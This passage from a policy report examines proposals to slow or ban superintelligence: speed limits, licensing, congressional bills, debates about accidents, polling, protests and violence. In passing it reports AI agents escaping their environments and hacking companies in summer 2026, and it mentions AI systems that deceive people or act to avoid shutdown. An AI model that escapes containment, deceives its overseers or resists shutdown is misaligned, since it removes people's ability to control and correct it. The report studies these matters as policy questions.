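Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The democracies would then agree on standards and speed limits, and finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has committed to the first step and begun working with such evaluators. According to The Decoder, Amodei had also called in June for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the US aviation regulator can ground aircraft.

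By November he wanted the law to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. A rule that people must do part of the work could act as one. If AI does a share *f* of a research project at *s* times human speed and people do the rest, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

If people must do a tenth of the work, AI can speed up research at most tenfold, however fast the AI becomes. If the human share is a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundredfold. The rule therefore limits research less as the human share shrinks, and a manager who approves results without reading them adds almost nothing to that share.

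A limit on self-improvement has a clear advantage over a compute cap because it targets the process that could leave people too little time to react. But it is harder to enforce, since the same model can write both ordinary programs and experiments on its successor. It also would not stop human researchers from reaching superintelligence more slowly, so on its own it could not satisfy Yudkowsky or Soares.

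Another option is to limit the risk itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a maximum that independent assessors would enforce, and gives the example of less than 1% existential risk per company per month. A company at that limit would run an 11% risk over a year, and four such companies with independent risks would together run a 38% risk. The 1% figure is only an illustration, but few people who fear extinction would regard it as a compromise.

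Some of these ideas have reached Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

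The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest towards pacing. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To set such limits, regulators would first need an agreed measure of capability, and compute is a poor one. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. MIRI's researchers cite a threefold yearly improvement in methods. At that rate, developers would by then be getting about five times as much from the same chips.

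None of the three was law in early December. Any federal rule would have to overcome both Trump's opposition and the companies' profit motive. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the profit motive among the obstacles to a slowdown.

### What ban campaigns ask for in the meantime

The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence, but its list of demands to governments in September 2026 did not include a ban on superintelligence. Aguirre asked every country to adopt four measures immediately:

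- Licences that companies must obtain before developing a system and again before releasing it.
- Liability for AI companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm.
- A halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement.
- Exclusion from the national market for companies that fail basic safety requirements.

He called proposals for pacing welcome but insufficient, and said companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Each of his measures could pass without the others, and a country could adopt most of them without waiting for a treaty. This is the clearest case of a ban campaign accepting less than a ban, at least for now.

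How much licensing would restrict developers depends on what the licences require. Aguirre wants companies to "guarantee" that their systems are controllable and safe. If regulators took that word literally, no frontier developer could get a licence, and the result would be stricter than the Statement, which doesn't restrict systems short of superintelligence. If regulators accepted good evidence instead, the industry could keep operating much as drug companies do.

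ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) also proposes a plan in stages. The first stage is national laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would license frontier developers and forbid AI that improves other AI or can break out of its environment, a rule that the agents of summer 2026 would have violated. In the second stage, countries would build international institutions strong enough to keep rivalry from undermining those laws. In the third, researchers would develop a science of intelligence and use it to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

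The plan treats licensing as part of a prohibition, so a government that adopted only the licences would omit the plan's main purpose. The 20 years are a target for how long the first stage should protect people, not a date on which the ban expires. But unlike ControlAI's British bill, the plan gives companies something to look forward to in its third stage.

### Could preventing accidents raise the risk?

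Licensing and testing are meant to prevent accidents. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that this has a hidden drawback for anyone who thinks a ban is needed. They imagine that in 2030 a safety tool stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed, so development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned further research in time.

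The philosophers count four ways in which humanity might survive. Science may hit a barrier, governments may ban the research, powerful AI may have no wish to destroy people, or people may reliably detect and disable systems that do. One of their examples is someone who is relatively hopeful about a ban and gives these a 5%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. The chance of disaster is then

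0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 48%

Suppose that preventing accidents lowered the chance of a ban from 30% to 20%. The risk would rise to 55% if detection did not improve. To offset that rise, the same work would have to increase detection's chance of success from 10% to more than 21%. Safety work can do harm on these assumptions, but the result depends entirely on how much a prevented accident reduces the chance of a ban, which nobody has measured.

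Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", in which campaigners prepare to turn an accident into support for a ban, but they do not conclude that people should let any given accident happen. They also see a reason to prefer liability, which makes companies pay after harm occurs, to licensing, which is more likely to prevent the harm. On this argument, two of Aguirre's four demands conflict. Liability has a weakness, though, because nobody could sue after human extinction.

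Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies can describe a small accident as a glitch they have fixed, a very large one may come too late, and a deceptive system may give no warning. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also have little credibility when they tried to exploit it.

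Sterri and Skjelbred themselves propose using anger about lost jobs. They think that rapid automation could unite workers in many countries behind a ban, whereas slow automation would let governments buy off each group in turn. Campaigners might therefore have to support faster automation at first and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a basic income. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is ethically dubious and could lead to authoritarian government or war. The proposal also has the credibility problem they find in the other strategy, since workers would hardly trust allies who had helped to put them out of work.

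Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally important sense, and that they only want more effort to go into what happens afterwards. This much more modest claim is hard to object to, but it fits poorly with preferring liability *because* it prevents fewer accidents. They add that protests over automation have usually led to delays rather than bans, and that angry workers in the United States have little influence over policy in China.

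The escapes in the summer of 2026 offer some evidence about how accidents affect policy. AI agents clearly caused them, nobody was hurt, and within weeks legislators had proposed bans in the United States and Britain. But the White House chose a voluntary accord, and OpenAI wrote a new test that its next model passed. Cappelen and colleagues had predicted that people would be tempted to think the fault behind an accident could be corrected. They also note that cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them. An accident seems to create an opening for stronger rules but doesn't determine which ones governments will choose, so campaigners benefit from having partial steps ready as well as a ban.

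### Where each group stands

Joining a march is weaker evidence of a group's position than writing a policy, so the table records it separately. Several groups support a measure only as part of a larger halt, which is different from accepting it on its own. "Unknown" does not mean that a group objects.

| Group | Licensing or official approval | Pause triggered by signs of danger | Mutual pause by companies | Limits on recursive self-improvement alone | Voluntary company rules |
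|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI | Endorsed as part of a halt, in MIRI's draft agreement | Unknown | Soares spoke at a march for it, according to Trazzi | Unknown; MIRI's draft restricts research as part of a halt | Unknown |
| PauseAI | Endorsed as part of a pause, in its own proposal | Unknown | Members marched for it, according to Tech Newsday | Unknown | Unknown |
| Future of Life Institute | Endorsed by Aguirre | Unknown | Endorsed in its 2023 letter | Endorsed by Aguirre, alongside other measures | Rejected as insufficient by Aguirre |
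| ControlAI | Endorsed as part of a prohibition, in *A Narrow Path* | Unknown | Unknown | Endorsed as part of a prohibition, in its British bill | Rejected as a defence to deliberate development, in its British bill |
| Stop AI | Ruled out for models at GPT-4's level or above, in its own proposal | Unknown | Took part in a protest for it, according to Fortune | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sanders and Casar | Endorsed for AI short of superintelligence, in their bill | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Rejected by Casar, according to Roll Call |
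| Existential Risk Observatory | Endorsed above a compute threshold, in the Existential Risk Observatory's treaty | Endorsed in the same treaty | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Endorsed, according to The Decoder | Unknown | Endorsed only as a verifiable global freeze, according to Betz | Endorsed by Amodei as a speed limit, alongside other measures | Endorsed by Amodei as a first step towards law |

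## Do uncompromising demands win support?

Most Americans tell pollsters they would support a pause in advanced AI development, and many would support a ban on superintelligence. Most also support rules that would let companies continue development, and when people had to choose in one poll, they clearly preferred the rules. Voters also rank AI well below the economy as an issue. The campaigns therefore have to turn broad but fairly weak support into pressure on governments, and they disagree about whether breaking the law helps.

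### The poll behind the Statement

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was shown to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted developers to go "as quickly as possible", which the institute describes as support for the status quo.

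The polling firm Bryson Gillette breaks both figures down in its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. People who said "never" made up 30 points of the 64%. Nearly half of the people the institute counts as supporters would therefore go further than its Statement, which allows the ban to be lifted.

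The 5% leaves out people who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. Including them raises the share to 16%, which is still a small minority. "Normal business processes" arguably describes the status quo better than "as quickly as possible".

Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI. It covered systems able to "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations", the enormous benefits supporters expected, and the extreme risks critics warned of. The description was reasonably balanced, but many respondents were probably giving an opinion on something they had only just read about.

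Bryson Gillette also found that people who knew more about AI were more worried. Among those who scored high on a knowledge test, 79% said possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored low. But people earned points on the test for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured whether they had heard the campaigners' warnings. Support for unrestricted development was highest among people who work in AI, at 52%.

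### Pause, ban or regulate

A poll from June 2026 shows best how much the alternatives on offer matter. The AI Policy Institute, which argues for government oversight of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports three questions that each made people choose between two policies:

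| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| A ban on systems more powerful than today's or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
| Mandatory safety standards or the same ban | 66% to 21% for standards |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when people could choose standards instead. Support for a ban on local data centres fell less, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative was a data centre with safety rules. Many people who choose a ban in a poll seem to be objecting to a lack of rules.

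Campaigners can fairly object to the last row of the table. The standards in the poll included safeguards to prevent AI from evading human control, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build those, so in his view the poll included an option that does not exist. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which is very close to the Statement's first condition.

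That 82% is probably too high, though, because some people agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. The 2023 survey described in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* measured this effect. In it, 71% said yes when asked whether they supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 37% said yes when asked instead whether they opposed it. These add up to 108%, so the wording must have shifted the answers by at least eight percentage points.

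PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* cites the same survey as evidence of public support, noting that 69% supported a six-month pause on some AI development and 63% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans. It also cites a British YouGov poll in which 74% wanted the government to prevent the quick creation of superhuman AI and over 60% supported a worldwide treaty banning superintelligence. When people can support each policy separately, a ban seems to get only a few percentage points less support than a pause.

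One reason may be that pollsters use "ban" and "pause" for similar policies. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll would have lasted until research proved the systems safe, so it was a conditional prohibition. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* measured support for a pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". That condition is easier to meet, and the pause resembles the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

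Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal itself. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans. But the question combined the bill's pause with its permanent ban, so respondents could not choose only the pause. The result is therefore weak evidence of support for the permanent ban.

Other polls from 2026 asked about companies, speed or regulation. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a survey by Bryson Gillette in which 58% of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This doesn't show that opposition has fallen since 2025, because the firm asked a different question and polled registered voters instead of all adults.

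AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, conducted the best of the independent polls, drawing its respondents at random from the population. Labow (2026) reports the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* and a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center also found majorities for more regulation.

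| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause until there are stronger regulations | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proved safe | 64% support |
| Future of Life Institute | The same | "Slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% support |
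| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 people, June–July 2026 | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 68% too little, 8% too much |
| Rutgers | Americans, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely US voters, September 2026 | A temporary pause plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
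| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters, late September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | The speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, the share of adults who supported a pause and the share who supported heavily regulated development add up to 137%, so at least 37% supported both. Most of these people would presumably be satisfied with either. The headline of a September 2026 CBS News poll was that Americans want to slow development but not stop it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)).

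The institute's poll is the only one of these that separates people who would never allow superintelligence from people who would wait for evidence. Its 30% is therefore the best available estimate of US support for a permanent ban, though it comes from a single survey whose sponsor has a stake in the issue.

### How much voters care

In May 2026, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, *Fox News Poll*, 2026). But voters can call many issues urgent. When asked in November to name the most important issue facing the country, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues, including AI (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

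Other surveys before the midterm elections found similar results. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup report, lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' top issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI. Three years earlier, fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), which drew on about 28 surveys.

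A politician who ignores the 64% therefore risks few votes, at least for now. Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on the issue. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A party that took up the cause could gain from it if AI became more important to voters, as 74% of those in the AI Policy Institute's survey expected it to.

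### Marches and a lawsuit

PauseAI relies on lobbying and legal demonstrations. Two people attended its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days in September 2026, when PauseAI also demonstrated outside the prime minister's residence in Downing Street.

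Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, credited the surge largely to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". PauseAI had been making much the same case for three years, but now someone from inside the industry had made it, soon after AI agents had hacked several companies. This suggests that news and credible witnesses bring in more supporters than the exact wording of a demand.

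On 21 November 2026 PauseAI marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Turnout was around 1,000 according to Mills (2026), *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, and in the hundreds according to Anadolu Ajansı, *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. Two weeks later, hundreds more marched with the environmental group Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK, behind giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, to demand tighter control of AI and a halt to the expansion of data centres. Both crowds were larger than the nearly 200 who marched in San Francisco in March, but far smaller than the number who had signed up online.

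Claims Journal reported that the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

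A lawsuit doesn't need a majority in Congress or Trump's signature. But the plaintiffs are asking a lot of a judge, who would have to stop an entire line of research under a law written mainly for dishonest or unfair trading. If they won, the halt would be easier to end than the Sanders–Casar ban, because courts can modify or lift their own orders when circumstances change.

### Blockades and trials

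Stop AI's members break the law openly and accept arrest. They have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police arrested several of them in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors brought charges including trespassing. In November 2025 an investigator for the city's public defender walked onto a theatre stage and handed Sam Altman a subpoena to testify in the protesters' case.

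Stop AI wanted a trial because it would put the risk of extinction before a jury. Defendants in such cases usually argue necessity, that they committed a minor crime to prevent a much greater harm. American courts generally require the harm to be imminent and the defendant to have had no reasonable legal alternative. Both requirements are hard to meet here. PauseAI's marches show that legal protest is available, and blocking a door for an afternoon does not stop a training run. A jury might still sympathise, and the publicity could matter more to Stop AI than an acquittal.

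### Violence

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after it learned of a possible threat from someone who had been involved with Stop AI. The group said it had expelled one of its founders, Sam Kirchner, and warned the police about him. Kirchner then disappeared.

The lockdown and the expulsion are established, but the reasons for the expulsion come from Stop AI. It alleged that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced non-violence. The group said the member feared Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies.

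A more serious case followed in April 2026, when police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatening OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors alleged that he had meant to kill Altman and was carrying a document about AI's danger to humanity. PauseAI condemned the attack and said the suspect had joined its online chat server but had no role in the organisation.

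Critics can reasonably ask whether warning that a handful of companies may kill everyone makes such attacks more likely, since some listeners may conclude that violence is justified. But Bengio, Hinton and many employees of the companies give similar warnings, and if they sincerely believe them, keeping quiet would also be dangerous. The campaigns can refuse to excuse violence and report threats, as Stop AI says it did with its own founder.

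They also make a practical argument against violence, which does not depend on how great the danger is. Yudkowsky argues that only law can prevent extinction, because an attack on one executive or laboratory would leave the others working. It would also make governments less willing to listen to anyone calling for a halt.

### Does a radical wing help the moderates?

Researchers call the influence of a movement's extremists on its moderates a radical flank effect. Stop AI might make PauseAI look reasonable by comparison, or it might make everyone who worries about superintelligence look dangerous.

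Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, for *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). Participants read about a moderate animal rights or climate group and about a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group, because it seemed less extreme by comparison, but radical aims alone did not.

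If that result carries over to AI, Stop AI's demand to destroy existing models doesn't increase support for PauseAI, though its blockades might. An uncompromising demand would have to attract support for itself.

Some evidence also comes from real protests. Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil activists blocked a London motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise was greater among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. But the study had no comparison group of people who missed the protests, so other news could explain part of the 2.6-point rise.

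The radicals themselves usually lose support. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which actions such as blocking roads or vandalism reduced support for the movement behind them, because observers found it harder to identify with the protesters. The findings are compatible if people turn against a disruptive group but warm to a calmer one with similar aims.

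A radical group's actions can raise support for a moderate group only if people can tell the two apart. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades, but PauseAI and Stop AI are young organisations with similar names. The public could easily blame PauseAI for something Stop AI had done, and PauseAI would then lose support too. The experiments also don't show that a small change in opinion leads to a law.

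### The 3.5% rule

Activists in many movements hope that a small, committed minority will be enough. They often cite the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who with Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. The non-violent ones succeeded about twice as often. Chenoweth later observed that none of the campaigns had failed once 3.5% of the population was actively taking part.

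In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people. In Britain it is about 2.4 million, roughly 2,400 times the higher estimate for PauseAI's November march. Chenoweth's own caveats in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020) make the figure a poor guide to AI policy, even for a campaign that reached it. The campaigns in the data were trying to overthrow a government or win a territory's independence, not pass a law. At least two, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011, failed despite passing the threshold. Chenoweth calls the figure a description of the past and warns against treating it as a target.

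A crowd of that size is also partly a sign that the movement has already won wide support. When 3.5% of people are willing to march, many more who stay at home probably agree with them, including some police officers, civil servants or legislators. Getting the same number onto the streets without that wider sympathy might achieve much less.

A worldwide halt adds a difficulty that the campaigns in Chenoweth's data did not face. Twelve million American marchers might persuade Congress to restrain American companies, but they would have no direct influence over the Chinese government. However, most of the successful campaigns in the data involved less than 3.5% of the population, and changing a law usually requires less upheaval than bringing down a government.
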